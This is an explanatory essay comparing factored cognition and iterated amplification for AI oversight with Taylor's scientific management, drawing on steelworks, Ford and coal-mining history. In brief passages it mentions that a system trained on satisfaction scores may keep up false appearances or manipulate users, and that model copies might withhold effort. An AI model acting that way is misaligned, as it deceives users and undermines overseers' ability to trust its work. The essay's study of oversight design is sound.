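# Does breaking AI oversight into small tasks repeat the failures of Taylorist work?

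## What factored cognition and scientific management are, and why they are compared

Factored cognition is a research programme in AI safety that studies whether people or machines can do hard thinking through small subtasks, each solvable without knowing the whole. Scientific management, or Taylorism, is the system that the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor (1856–1915) developed for machine shops and steelworks. Managers studied and standardised each operation and took over planning from the workers. Both rely on task decomposition, in which someone splits a task into subtasks, workers do or check these separately, and someone recombines the results. AI researchers adopted the idea largely because they expect to supervise systems whose work no single person can judge. Critics liken this approach to Taylorism and expect it to fail in the ways that divided work has failed before.

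### The overseer's problem

An overseer is the person or AI system that judges whether another system's work is correct and acceptable. The job is often easy. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can see whether a photograph is labelled correctly. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) is about tasks "beyond human scale", such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No one person can do such a task, or take in enough of the material to tell whether an AI system is doing it well.

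An overseer who judges decisions by their results may wait years for an answer. For a city's transit plan, the wait is about ten years. The usual shortcut is a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to go along with what people want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. A system trained hard on satisfaction scores may learn to keep up false appearances or to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

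Many of the questions people would most like to delegate are also fuzzy tasks. Unlike crisp tasks, these have no clear criteria for success, and competent judges may disagree about them. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who founded the non-profit research organisation Ought, gives the examples of whether to have a particular medical procedure and what the risks of deploying a given AI system are.

The argument for decomposing oversight is that a person who cannot judge a whole task may still be able to judge parts of it. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) assumes that a person can break a given piece of the task into smaller components, and can do very small instances of the task unaided. For instance, a person could split defending a set of servers and routers into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The smallest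 subtasks are questions like whether one line of a log file looks suspicious. This breakdown covers the interaction between attacks because the person who split the task thought to list it.

Another argument for factored cognition is that it lets an overseer see the reasoning steps behind a system's results. Ought's *Factored Cognition* distinguishes supervising these steps from supervising only the final results. If people have endorsed every kind of step, a bad outcome can only come from a sequence of endorsed steps. In a talk on the project, Ought (2018) called this far from a guarantee but a much better starting point than judging outputs alone.

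Factored cognition is proposed for cases where no competent person who understands the whole task is available, which affects what a split workflow should be compared with. The proposal does not imply that splitting a task works better than giving it to such a person.

### Small questions for isolated workers

Ought introduced factored cognition with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes at a computer to answer a question, but can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy is as able and motivated as the original and has its own 15 minutes, but works so fast that its answer comes back at once. The person can do more this way than they could alone. If each copy also has 100 copies of its own, there are 10,101 workers and about 2,500 hours of thought, more than a working year, but no one works on the problem for more than 15 minutes. Ought wanted to know what such an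 arrangement could and could not do.

In the version Stuhlmüller presented in 2018, each worker gets one question in a separate workspace. The worker can answer it or ask subquestions, which go to other people in other workspaces, and a budget limits the size of the resulting tree of questions. Only questions and answers pass between workspaces. Workers are isolated so that everything that shapes a step is on the record and nobody builds up private understanding that an overseer can't inspect.

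Splitting a task into small parts limits each worker's context, which is what they know beyond the wording of their subtask, including the overall goal, the other parts, the history and the surroundings. Ought eased this limit with pointers, which are references that a worker can pass along and open as needed. For example, a question about a novel can include a pointer to the novel instead of its full text.

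Some work divides easily into small tasks. Multiplication of large numbers breaks into smaller multiplications and a sum, and a rough estimate of an unknown quantity breaks into estimates of its components. Stuhlmüller gave a much harder example, a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A reader who gets that far has solved many easier exercises and built up concepts. Workers with 15 minutes each would have to replace that slow learning with something written down, and he was not sure how they could.

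### HCH, and one tree worked through

Paul Christiano called the idealised version of this arrangement HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". HCH's answer to a question is the answer a person would give if they could put subquestions to HCH. Defining this recursion in levels removes the apparent circularity. HCH₀(Q) is a person's unaided answer to question Q, HCHₙ₊₁(Q) is the same person's answer when they can put subquestions to HCHₙ, and HCH is the limit as n goes to infinity. Nobody can run it, because the number of copies grows exponentially with depth. It serves as a target, defining precisely what a careful person would conclude with almost unlimited help. Researchers dispute whether it is a good target.

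The small tree below shows how factored cognition works. It is a shortened adaptation of Christiano and colleagues' sketch of how to compare two designs for a public transit system, and its figures are invented.

- Should the city build the tram or the bus lanes?
  - Which would serve passengers better?
  - Which would cost less over thirty years?
    - What would each cost to build?
      - What have comparable projects cost per kilometre?
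      - How long is the proposed route?
    - What would each cost to run per year?
  - What could go wrong with each?

Workers pass questions down the tree and answers back up. At the leaves, one worker finds that comparable trams cost 40 million per kilometre to build and comparable bus lanes 8 million, while another reads off the plan that the route is 10 kilometres long. The worker above them multiplies these and reports 400 million for the tram and 80 million for the bus lanes. A separate worker estimates running costs at 5 million a year for the tram and 17 million for the buses. The worker answering the thirty-year question adds thirty years of running costs to each building cost, gets 550 million for the tram and 590 million for the buses, and reports that the tram is cheaper by 40 million. The person at the root weighs that against the answers on service and risk. This last step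 requires value judgements about which passengers matter most and how much risk the city should accept, which can't be looked up.

Christiano and colleagues' fuller outline has a branch that the tree above lacks, on how to trade immediate costs against distant ones and what interest the city would pay on its debt. At 4 per cent, thirty yearly payments of 1 million are worth about 17.3 million today. At that rate, the tram costs roughly 486 million and the bus lanes 374 million, so the bus lanes are cheaper by more than 110 million. Every leaf in the original tree was true and every sum was right, so an overseer who checked each of them would have approved them all. The tree still made the tram look cheaper, because it left out the question of how to weigh present costs against future ones.

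### Iterated amplification

Since nobody can run HCH, Christiano and colleagues proposed to approach it by training. Iterated amplification trains a model to imitate an overseer who has the help of copies of the current model, and then repeats the process with the new model. With H for the human overseer and X for the model, it goes like this:

1. X starts out answering at random, so its help is useless. H answers what H can answer alone, and X learns to copy those simple answers.
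2. H takes a somewhat harder question, splits it, gives the subquestions to copies of X, and decides on an answer after seeing theirs. The whole team is written Amplifyᴴ(X).
3. X trains to predict the team's answer directly from the question.
4. H now works with copies of the improved X, which makes the team better than before, and X has a new target to chase.

Iterated amplification most closely resembles AlphaZero, a game-playing system in which a neural network learns to reproduce the results of a long search that the network itself guides. In AlphaZero, the rules of the game determine who won, but iterated amplification has no such outside standard. A good answer is defined only by how H splits questions and combines the answers to the parts. To save H time, Christiano and colleagues also trained a second model to predict H's choices and used it to generate most of the training data.

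Short working times also have a practical purpose, because a model needs many recorded examples of what people do in order to imitate them. Ten years of full-time work, at 2,000 hours a year, yields one ten-year example or about 120,000 ten-minute examples. Researchers can also start collecting ten-minute examples within a week. Because each example covers a narrow piece of work and records its inputs, a model has some chance of learning how those inputs led to the result. Ought knew of no other concrete way to turn deliberation into training data.

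The 2018 experiments tested the training loop on five toy problems. In one, the model had to compute where an element ends up after k applications of a permutation σ, for k up to 64. The splitting rule, σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), turns a question about 2k steps into two questions about k steps. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting rule per task, while ordinary training took tens of millions of worked examples. So the loop can work when someone supplies a good way of splitting. A hand-written algorithm took the human's place in every case, and Christiano and colleagues say that the results provide no evidence on whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

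The tree of subtasks exists only to produce training data, and the finished model may solve problems in a quite different, holistic way. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage, since solving parts independently is often much less efficient than considering a problem whole. But when an overseer uses decomposition to check finished work, the check itself remains divided into subtasks, and anything they leave out goes unchecked.

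### Taylor's shop

Taylor observed that tradesmen learned by watching each other, and so did the same job in dozens of ways. In *Principles of Scientific Management*, Taylor (1911) argued that one method was always quicker and better than the rest, and that only systematic study of motions and times could find it. Taylor (1911) wrote in *Shop Management* that "all possible brain work should be removed from the shop", and he gave that work, including the study of methods, to a planning department. For each job, the department's clerks gave the machinist an instruction card listing the tools to use, the starting point and depth of each cut, the speed of the machine and the time the operation should take.

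The machinist now answered to eight bosses instead of the old foreman. Each had one function, such as the inspector, who was responsible for the quality of the work. Workers reported to the planning room on printed cards, and the office would not enter a man's pay until he had filled in his card. Under what Taylor called the exception principle, managers read condensed reports in which an assistant had already marked any departures from the standard. According to *Shop Management*, this system let a company use comparatively cheap men even on complicated work. When a man could not carry out the instructions, a designated foreman had to find the right person to resolve the problem.

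Taylor knew that many people would disapprove of a planning department that did the workers' thinking for them. Harry Braverman, the most influential of his later critics, interpreted the system in *The Degradation of Work* as a way for management to control how workers did every task, on the principle that any decision left to the worker limited the manager. The charge of deskilling comes from this interpretation. Deskilling is the loss of skill, or of the need for it, when work is narrowed or the judgement it requires is moved elsewhere.

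AI oversight most resembles scientific management in agent pipelines, where several AI agents pass work between them, often directed by an orchestrator, an agent that plans and assigns the work. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) treats division of labour as a central organising principle of these systems, some of which fix every role and the order of work before anything runs. Another survey, *Large Language Model-based Data Science Agent* (2025), has a separate category for designs in which some agents plan and others execute. The planning model in *Sherlock* (2025) is instructed to make each subtask "well-defined, self-contained, and easy to execute by a single agent". That would also describe a good instruction card, though the prompt warns against splitting tasks too finely. In *WorkflowOps* (2026), a model divides each task into three to seven subtasks.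 A program checks that the dependencies among them contain no loops, but whether the division makes sense depends on the model.

A different comparison has a similar name. Birnbaum and Somers (2022), in *Past as prologue*, looked for parallels between Taylorism and the use of machine learning to assess and manage employees. In that comparison the AI system supervises people, whereas in the one discussed here it is supervised and is often one of the workers as well.

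### Three claims to test

"Taylorism" can be little more than an insult, so it helps to split the criticism into claims that evidence could settle. Critics claim that work divided into narrow, checkable units loses context, the ability to correct errors, and judgement.

A good test of whether missing context harms the work would give the same subtask to two groups of equally able workers. One group would see only the subtask, while the other would also see the goal and the neighbouring parts. The claim that missing context does harm gains support if the first group does clearly worse, or if parts that pass their individual checks don't fit together. It loses support if isolated workers with well-written questions do as well as the others, and they might even do better. Miton and Jackson, whose work the Stanford Graduate School of Business describes, point to rules against conversation while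 a crew lands an aircraft, and to car controls that hide the engine from the driver. Miton considers such limits on information a worthwhile trade, though they widen the gap between using something and understanding it.

The worry about error correction is that people who see only their own part of the work may miss mistakes that someone who sees the whole would notice. Someone who sits through a whole meeting will speak up on hearing a plan that failed last week, but someone who leaves after delivering a report won't be there to hear it. An experimenter can test this by falsifying one leaf answer in some trees and removing a necessary question from others, as with the interest rate above, then counting how often the divided arrangement catches the fault compared with a single reviewer who has the same total time. If step-by-step checking finds more of both kinds of error, the worry is unfounded.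 If it finds the false answers but misses the missing questions, the worry is justified for the plan but not for the individual answers, and a designer would know to assign the extra reviewer to the plan.

Judgement is the hardest of the three to test, because it matters most on fuzzy tasks, which have no answer key. The best available yardstick is probably the verdict of experts who have had time to study a whole case that is small enough for them to take in. The critics' case would be stronger if verdicts assembled from parts differed from the experts' verdicts much more on fuzzy tasks than on crisp ones. It would be weaker if asking someone explicitly for a value judgement led to verdicts that the experts, on reflection, preferred to their own. The deskilling version of the claim is that people who handle only fragments may gradually become worse at recognising when the whole has gone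 wrong. Only observation over months or years could settle that.

All three reflect a suspicion that the arrangement is brittle, meaning that it performs well in the cases planned for but fails sharply when a part errs, the case is unusual or the plan is wrong. A high average score on ordinary cases is very little evidence of how brittle it is. How much this matters depends on the use. For training, Christiano and colleagues need the team to be only slightly better than one copy of the model, so ten agents that do 10 per cent better than one are enough. But someone deciding whether to trust a particular verdict needs to know how the arrangement behaves when something goes wrong.

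### A factory hand and a copy of a model

Nobody disputes that the workers in the two systems differ. Taylor wanted to eliminate "soldiering", the practice of deliberately working slowly and hiding from the employer how fast the job could be done. He thought it was almost universal, and rational, because employers soon cut the piece rate of a man who showed he could work faster. Christiano and colleagues describe copies of X that train exclusively to solve the problem in front of them, so the coordinator has no incentives, politics or conflicting preferences to manage. That is a specification for the training, which a given model may or may not meet. A factory worker can also meet others and organise outside work, which a copy that exists for one subtask cannot do.

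Shop workers differ from one another, and over the years each learns tricks that aren't written on any instruction card. Copies of one AI model start out identical, which makes them prone to correlated errors. This means that several workers or checkers tend to make mistakes on the same item, so their agreement proves little. A copy also carries nothing over from one subtask to the next unless someone gives it a record to read. Delay matters less for copies, which can work one after another on a problem that can't be split into simultaneous parts, and the arrangement doesn't need to be efficient in training.

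The largest difference may be in who does the thinking. Taylor wanted cheaper men at the machines than in the planning room. In HCH, all workers are equally able, and any worker above the leaves may split a question again or begin by asking what approach to take, so planning happens throughout the tree. A pipeline loses this distributed planning if one orchestrator writes every subtask and the other agents only execute them, even if all the agents run on the same model.

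## What dividing up work did in factories and mines

Planners who write every instruction have to know more about the job than the people doing it, but Taylor began by knowing much less. As foreman of the machine shop at the Midvale Steel Company in Philadelphia, he estimated that the workmen's combined knowledge and skill were ten times his own. Scientific management was his way of writing that knowledge down. How well it worked matters to anyone who now writes subtasks for workers who will see nothing else.

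### Taylor's method, step by step

Taylor gave managers four duties. They had to develop a science for each element of the work to replace rule of thumb. They had to select and train the workmen, who until then had picked their own trades and taught themselves. They had to cooperate with the men so that the work followed the science. And they had to take over whatever they were better suited to do than the workmen. Taylor put this at about half of the work and responsibility, including all the planning.

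In most trades, a man with a stopwatch and a ruled notebook could develop the science:

1. Find ten or fifteen men, preferably from different firms and regions, who are especially good at the job.
2. Write down the exact motions each man makes and the tools he uses.
3. Time every motion and pick the quickest way of making it.
4. Strike out motions that are false, slow or useless.
5. Join the quickest motions and the best tools into one series, and teach that to everyone until somebody finds a quicker one.

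The last step depends on the parts being independent. A bricklayer may pick up a brick quickly because of where he has just put his feet, and the same movement may be slower after another man's footwork. Someone has to try out the assembled series to find this out, and Taylor's five steps don't include such a test.

Once the standard was set, the office planned each man's work at least a day ahead and wrote it on his instruction card. A man who did the task correctly within the time allowed earned 30 to 100 per cent on top of ordinary wages. Taylor thought many workmen would pay little attention to written instructions if left to themselves, so foremen went round the shop explaining them and, when necessary, demonstrated the job. Comparisons between the instruction card and a prompt can easily overlook this teaching.

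Tools had to be uniform as well, because a time standard means little if one man has better steel than another. *Shop Management* says that uniformly second-class tools are better than a mixture of first, second and third class. The system greatly changed who could do the work. When Taylor left the Bethlehem Steel Company in Pennsylvania, former labourers made up about 95 per cent of the men on bonus at its roughing machines, which cut forgings to their rough shape, and about 25 per cent of those at its finishing machines. Some forgings weighed many tons, so the company was trusting former labourers with expensive pieces.

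New workers often complained that they were not allowed to think or move without someone interfering. Taylor answered that a surgeon also learns each element of the work under close supervision, and is no narrower than the frontiersman who had to be his own doctor, carpenter and soldier. The comparison is fair for training, but a trained surgeon decides what to do when an operation goes wrong, while a trained machinist under Taylor's system still got his instructions from the planning room. Taylor did want managers to test any improvement a worker suggested, but workers could not adopt changes on their own.

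### The pig-iron story and the company's own report

Taylor's best-known demonstration of the method was with men loading pig iron at Bethlehem in 1899. He told a congressional committee in 1912 that he liked to begin with this example because it was the simplest work men do, and that some people now thought scientific management meant loading pig iron.

As Taylor tells it, a gang of about 75 men was carrying 92-pound bars of iron up a plank and onto railway wagons, each man loading an average of 12½ long tons a day. He and his assistants calculated that a first-class man should load 47 or 48. They watched the gang for three or four days, picked out four men, looked into their histories and habits, and chose a thrifty man whom Taylor called Schmidt. They offered him $1.85 a day instead of $1.15. A man with a watch told Schmidt when to lift and when to sit down, and by half past five he had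 loaded 47½ tons, which is about 1,156 bars, or one every 31 seconds for ten hours. Taylor says that Schmidt practically never failed to keep up this pace over the next three years.

Taylor based the story's scientific standing on a law of fatigue. Carl Barth, the best mathematician among his associates, concluded from earlier experiments that a man handling 92-pound bars could be under load for at most 43 per cent of the day, or 58 per cent if the bars weighed half as much. Taylor added that the man best suited to the work was too stupid to know what "percentage" meant, and so could never have worked by the law without supervision. Yet a few pages earlier, Taylor wrote that this same man had bought a plot of land on labourer's wages and was building a house on it before and after work.

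In 1974 Charles Wrege and Amedeo Perroni compared Taylor's account with a June 1899 report by two of his assistants, James Gillespie and Hartley Wolle. Harada's Japanese-language paper *On Taylor's "Pig-Iron Handling Experiment"* (1977) reviews most of their findings point by point. Company records for March 1899 support Taylor's starting figure, giving 12.8 tons per man, but much of the rest of his account does not hold up. Taylor wrote of 80,000 tons of iron, but the assistants recorded about 10,000. To set the standard, they had ten of the best men load at top speed. Together the men moved 16 tons in 14 minutes and exhausted themselves. Gillespie and Wolle put a first-class man's top speed at 75 tons in a ten-hour day, then took off 40 per cent for rest and unavoidable delays to reach 45. They did not use the law of fatigue. Harada calculates that the men's rate in the trial was less than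 69 tons per man per day, which would have given a standard of about 41 after the same deduction.

Nobody selected Schmidt scientifically, either. The assistants first chose ten men, most of them Hungarian. The men refused to work at piece rates, and the company dismissed them the next day. Seven men from another gang then volunteered. Five turned up, loaded about 32 tons each and looked tired, and only three came back the next morning. By that afternoon the only man left in the piecework gang was Henry Noll, the real Schmidt, who weighed 135 pounds. Dismissed men threatened their replacements, two of whom asked for their old jobs back because they feared for their lives.

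Taylor also left out a change in how the men loaded. Usually, eight to twelve men worked on one wagon, with two standing inside to stack what the rest carried. They got in each other's way. The assistants first devised a metal fitting that let one man fix the plank in place quickly. Then, when they had too few men left for a gang, they gave each man his own wagon. Noll loaded 45¾ tons on his first day working this way. Piece rates and hard work no doubt account for much of the famous increase, but some of it probably came from undoing a division of labour.

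Noll was less steady than Schmidt. The assistants' figures for the first half of June cover eleven days of his work, averaging 45.9 tons a day, with a low of 30.7 and a high of 68.3. On six of those days he loaded less than 47½ tons.

Harada thinks none of this changes the essential picture, because Taylor's version and the assistants' version both describe a company getting far more work out of its men. But the differences matter for judging a planning office. The standard came from a short burst of fast work and a round-number allowance, and the published account left out the men's refusals. Someone who read only Taylor's book would have thought the office understood the work much better than it did.

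### What the gains were, and where they came from

Although that story has been discredited, other work in this period did achieve gains. Taylor's own strongest example is metal cutting. The best treated steel could cut a given metal at about 60 feet a minute, compared with 12 for good carbon steel, but most shops used a mix of steels with edges ground to each man's preference. In the shops that Taylor reorganised, fewer than one machine in a hundred had been set by its maker to anywhere near the right speed. A machinist could not have corrected this from experience at one lathe, because he would have needed years of experiments, new pulleys and different tools.

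However, this gain came from research, which did not in itself require anyone in the shop to stop thinking. Barth and others put the results onto slide rules that machinists with no mathematics used every day. A firm could have given such a slide rule to a skilled man and left the rest of the job to him. Taylor's system both applied the research and separated planning from execution, so we cannot tell from the resulting output how much the separation contributed.

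The best evidence on dividing work comes from a much larger study, Hand and Machine Labor, published in 1899. In the 1890s the US Commissioner of Labor, Carroll Wright, sent agents to compare how workers made the same product by hand and by machine. The study covers more than 600 products, operation by operation. To make ten ploughs by hand, two workmen took 1,180 hours in 11 operations, while by machine 52 workmen took about 37½ hours between them in 97 operations.

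Inanimate power, chiefly steam, accounted for only between a quarter and a third of the factories' advantage in time, according to *Mechanization Takes Command?* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2022), which compared operation times with and without it. Factories had mechanised only about half of the operations. Atack and colleagues count a finer division of labour and high-volume production among the important causes of the remaining advantage. They can't credit all of it to the division of labour, because a factory making thousands of ploughs could also buy better tools, keep its materials flowing and avoid setting up each job afresh. Still, a very large body of evidence counts against the claim that splitting work is generally a mistake.

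These were also good cases for splitting up work. Someone already knew how to make a plough, the parts stayed the same from one plough to the next, and a part that didn't fit was usually easy to notice.

### Refusing and leaving

Resistance to Taylor began before he had a system. As a gang boss at Midvale, he tried to get more out of the lathes by cutting piece rates, discharging men and hiring new ones. In response, the men broke their machines, made the damage look accidental, and told the superintendent that an incompetent foreman had overstrained the machines. Taylor got the superintendent's backing and fined whoever had charge of a broken machine. Over about three years, output rose, and in many cases doubled. When friends among the workmen asked him privately whether they should produce more, he told them that in their place he would also fight against doing so.

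In August 1911, moulders at the Watertown Arsenal, an army works in Massachusetts, walked out in a dispute that began when a foundry worker refused to work against a stopwatch, according to Aitken's *Scientific Management in Action*. The Swedish essay *Den första strejken och dess följdverkningar* (2020) recounts that officers had already tried Taylor's methods in several arsenals with little or no opposition from the workers. But Dwight Merrick, who timed the work at Watertown, was neither an officer nor an expert moulder who had risen to foreman. Taylor wanted shop foremen who could demonstrate a job to the man they were correcting, which Merrick was unlikely to be able to do in a foundry.

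The walkout led to hearings in Congress, which from 1915 used the bills that funded the army's works to ban stopwatch studies and bonus payments there. Aitken argues that the promoters of scientific management naively ignored the emotional side of working life. The historian Daniel Nelson puts some of the blame on firms applying the system selectively. One theme of *A Mental Revolution*, his collection on scientific management after Taylor, is that piecemeal use of time study made the movement unpopular with organised labour. Watertown is good evidence that skilled men resented the stopwatch, but much weaker evidence about the quality of divided work, because the men did not walk out over bad castings.

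At the Ford Motor Company's Detroit factory, workers mostly objected by not coming back. Raff and Summers (1986) report in *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* that in 1913 Ford hired 50,448 men to maintain an average workforce of 13,623, a turnover of 370 per cent. On a typical day about a tenth of the workforce was absent, and 1,300 or 1,400 inexperienced replacements had to fill in. More than 7,300 men left in March. Of these, 11 per cent formally quit, the company discharged 18 per cent, and the other 71 per cent had missed five days in a row without an excuse.

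Ford could tolerate this turnover partly because a new man could learn a narrow job quickly. A workshop of all-round mechanics could not have replaced its whole staff nearly four times in a year. The moving chassis line can't explain the March departures, since it started only that autumn, but Ford had already split much of the work into small, repetitive jobs. Long hours, hard supervision and plentiful work elsewhere in Detroit will have played a part too, and the turnover figures do not separate these causes.

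In January 1914 Ford roughly doubled pay to five dollars a day for workers who qualified. Turnover fell to 54 per cent that year and 16 per cent the next. Raff and Summers read the raise as a response to the kind of labour problems that efficiency-wage theories describe, in which an employer pays more than the going rate because better-paid workers stay longer and work harder. Two years later Raff had changed his mind. In *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford* (1988), he found those theories implausible in this case and argued that Ford shared its profits because it feared collective action by its workers. On either reading, Ford paid workers to stay and cooperate, and left their jobs as narrow as before.

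### Coal that one shift cut and another had to clear

Coal mining shows in more detail how dividing work can itself cause trouble, because the work passed through several hands in a fixed order. Eric Trist, a social psychologist at the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, studied what happened when British mines changed from getting coal by hand to the mechanised longwall method. Their 1951 paper, *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, describes the older arrangement as work done by small, self-organised groups. Typically two or three men worked a short stretch of coal together and did everything from cutting to loading. They chose their own workmates and set their own pace, and whoever cut the coal badly had to shovel it himself.

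The longwall method opened a single face nearly 200 yards long, and about 40 men worked it in a cycle of three shifts. On the cutting shift, men undercut the seam with a machine, drilled holes for explosives and cleared the small coal out of the cut. On the ripping shift, others moved the conveyor forward and extended the access tunnels. On the filling shift, twenty fillers, each with his own stretch of face, shovelled the loosened coal onto the conveyor. Each man had one task, which had its own rate of pay.

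Faults in one task disrupted later ones in the cycle. If a man left gummings in the undercut, the coal above had nowhere to drop when the shot went off, and a filler had to hack it out hours later. If the belt men built the conveyor badly, it could stop in the middle of the filling shift and hold up all twenty fillers. If even one filler couldn't clear his stretch, the cutters on the next shift couldn't run their machine along the face, and the mine could lose the whole cycle. Each man might still have finished his own task by the standard his pay depended on.

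Finding the fault late also made it hard to trace. A filler facing coal that would not come down might have met a bad patch in the seam or an earlier shift's careless work, and the men who knew which had gone home. The shifts blamed one another, and they could not settle the argument because they did not meet at the face. The only person responsible for the whole cycle was the deputy, an official who had to coordinate the shifts by persuasion and bargaining. Trist and Bamforth also describe men looking after themselves at the expense of others, keeping output low and staying away when the strain got too much. Their evidence came largely from detailed conversations with about twenty informants over two years. It is good for tracing how a fault passed from one shift to the next, but much less useful for estimating how often this happened.

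Trist et al. later compared two teams of 41 men working similar faces in the same seam with the same equipment. One team kept the usual single-task jobs. Members of the other, "composite" team moved between several tasks, regulated their own work and split their pay equally. When they finished their shift's usual task, they went straight on to the next task in the cycle.

| | Single-task team | Composite team |
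|---|---|---|
| Main tasks worked by each man, on average | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Absence, as a percentage of possible shifts | 20.0 | 8.2 |
| Absence because of accidents alone | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Cycles running late at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Output, as a percentage of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

The lateness figures fit the account of faults passing from one shift to the next particularly well, since they measure whether work was ready for the next shift. The comparison covers only two teams, though, and the faces differed slightly in the thickness of the seam and the bands of stone in it. The men in the composite team also had wider skills, could choose who did what, and all lost money if the cycle stopped. The figures cannot show which of these differences mattered most.

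They do rule out the idea that the machinery demanded the single-task arrangement, because both teams used the same method of mining and one of them organised the work differently. Allsop and Wray, in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, found that group working survived changes to the payment system and new technology. It ended only with full automation, which included surveillance that let managers see what the miners were doing.

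### Braverman's thesis and its critics

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman, who had trained as a coppersmith, argued that Taylor had stated openly what modern management usually does. Managers collect the knowledge that craftsmen used to hold, and their monopoly on it gives them control. Dividing the work also saves money. A craftsman is paid for his hardest skill even while he does something easy, so an employer who splits the job can pay for each part separately, usually at a lower rate. Braverman expected this to continue through the twentieth century, in offices as well as factories, leaving a few people who planned and many who needed little training.

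The pay and hiring at Bethlehem fit this account well, but it has several problems as a description of industry in general. Braverman took much of his evidence on scientific management from Taylor's writings, which firms seldom followed. In *Scientific Management, Systematic Management, and Labor, 1880–1915*, Nelson (1974) compared what companies did with the published system and found "only a superficial resemblance". Nelson saw scientific management mainly as a way to coordinate factories that built on earlier efforts to make management systematic, and less as a solution to the labour problem.

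Braverman also deliberately left out how workers responded, and their response affected whether management got the control it wanted over each step. Congress banned the stopwatch in army works, and the miners kept their self-governing groups for decades.

Economic historians have raised a different objection, about what caused deskilling. Atack, Margo and Rhode, in *Deskilling*, used the Hand and Machine Labor study to test whether powered machinery led less skilled operatives to replace craftsmen. They found that inanimate power did cause deskilling, but accounted for only 7 to 15 per cent of the deskilling they observed in the move from hand to machine work. This is mixed evidence for Braverman. The deskilling was real, and since machinery explains little of it, the way managers organised the work could explain much of the rest. But so could other factors, such as a larger market or a supply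 of cheap labour, and the percentage alone doesn't show which mattered.

The effect of technology on skill also changed over time. Indirect evidence suggests that factory investment in the nineteenth century favoured the least skilled workers. Much of the later evidence suggests that new technology raised demand for educated workers, or for those at the top and bottom at the expense of the middle. Braverman's thesis therefore fits the nineteenth century better than the twentieth, which he wrote about. A narrower version survives these objections. Employers can split a skilled job so that the people doing it no longer need to understand it, and they did this on a large scale. This doesn't establish that the average worker in the whole economy became less skilled, because new skilled jobs can appear elsewhere as old ones are split up.

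None of this research directly measures whether people in narrowed jobs became worse at noticing when the work as a whole had gone wrong. Wages and job titles are poor evidence of this effect, which is the part of deskilling that an overseer should worry about most.

### Failures of motive and failures of information

These failures had motivational and informational causes, which call for different remedies. Some workers knew how to do the job well enough but were bored, resentful or underpaid, so they quit, stayed away or held back effort. Others were willing but did the wrong thing, or could not fix a fault, because they lacked information that someone else had or that nobody discovered until too late.

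A rough way to tell these failures apart is to imagine replacing every worker with one who has the same skills and sees the same things, but never tires and always does their honest best. Ford's turnover would disappear, as would the machine-breaking at Midvale and most of the quarrel at Watertown. Some of the gummings left in the mine would go too, because no one would be careless. But a careful cutter who never sees the filling shift may still not know which small shortcuts cause trouble there, and a filler who can't reach the cutters still can't explain the problem to them. The planners at Bethlehem would still have based a day's work on a 14-minute sprint.

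The failures in this record had three main informational causes. Workers could not see the whole process, so they could not tell when a properly finished part would fail at the next stage. Know-how that was never written on the instruction card was lost when the people who had it left or stopped using it. Feedback came late, as it does when a factory relies on inspection at the end of the line, and by then more work may have been built on the mistake. The composite teams reduced all three problems to some extent by letting the same people work on several stages, and Toyota later used a similar idea in car production.

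In practice, problems of motive and problems of information tended to cause each other. Soldiering, a problem of motive in which men deliberately worked slowly, put false times into the office's plans. At Ford, each man who left took with him whatever he had learned. In the mine, the information problem came first: late discovery led to blame, and blame led to absence. A manager who saw only the absence might have offered more money, which can bring men back to work but gives the cutters no information about their cuts.

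Some of the historical cases matter more than others for AI oversight. Ford's 370 per cent turnover has little bearing on copies of a model, which can't quit. Withheld effort is harder to dismiss, since training may not rule it out. The informational failures don't depend on the workers being human, and can arise wherever a worker gets a written subtask, returns a result and never learns what became of it. Most proposed workflows also keep some people to check answers or settle disputes, and a person who spends the day approving fragments can get bored and careless.

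## Deciding whether a task can be split

Factories could divide the making of a plough into 97 operations because somebody already knew how a plough was put together. The designer of an oversight workflow often lacks that knowledge. The task needs splitting because nobody can understand all of it, so the designer has to guess how the parts affect one another before anyone has done them.

### Strong and weak links

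The standard account of when such a guess can work comes from *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) by Herbert Simon, who studied organisations and human problem solving. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the links between its subsystems are weak, but not negligible, compared with the links within them. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends only on their aggregate behaviour, not on their inner details.

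His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, temperatures vary widely from cubicle to cubicle. After several hours, the cubicles within each room are about equally warm, but the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Predicting those last few days takes only one thermometer per room.

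Simon wrote the links as a table of numbers, rᵢⱼ, giving the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. The rate is large for neighbours in the same room, small for neighbours on either side of a room wall, and zero for cubicles with no common wall. Listing the cubicles room by room puts all the large numbers into square blocks along the table's diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is at most a small number ε.

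For an overseer, rᵢⱼ would measure how much the right answer to one question changes when the answer to another changes. Questions in the same block belong with the same worker, or at least on the same branch. In the tram example, the price per kilometre and the length of the route belong together, and the rest of the tree uses only their product, 400 million.

Simon called this a rather strong property. Only a tiny fraction of conceivable systems have it, and that fraction shrinks as ε gets smaller. But he thought it was common in nature and society, with exceptions. In an economy, for instance, the price of most goods depends mainly on a few other goods, but consumption has strong links to nearly every industry, so he had to treat it separately. The interest rate in the tram example is similar. It affects every cost in later years, so it doesn't belong to any one branch, and someone who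 splits the question by looking for separate blocks can easily leave it out.

Simon was also writing about systems that already exist. He argued that complex systems with stable parts have time to evolve and others mostly don't, which would explain why so many of the systems we find have such parts. But a question about a system can't always be split the way the system can. A company's departments work fairly independently, but whether its accounts give an honest picture may depend on a sale that one department recorded and a refund that another promised.

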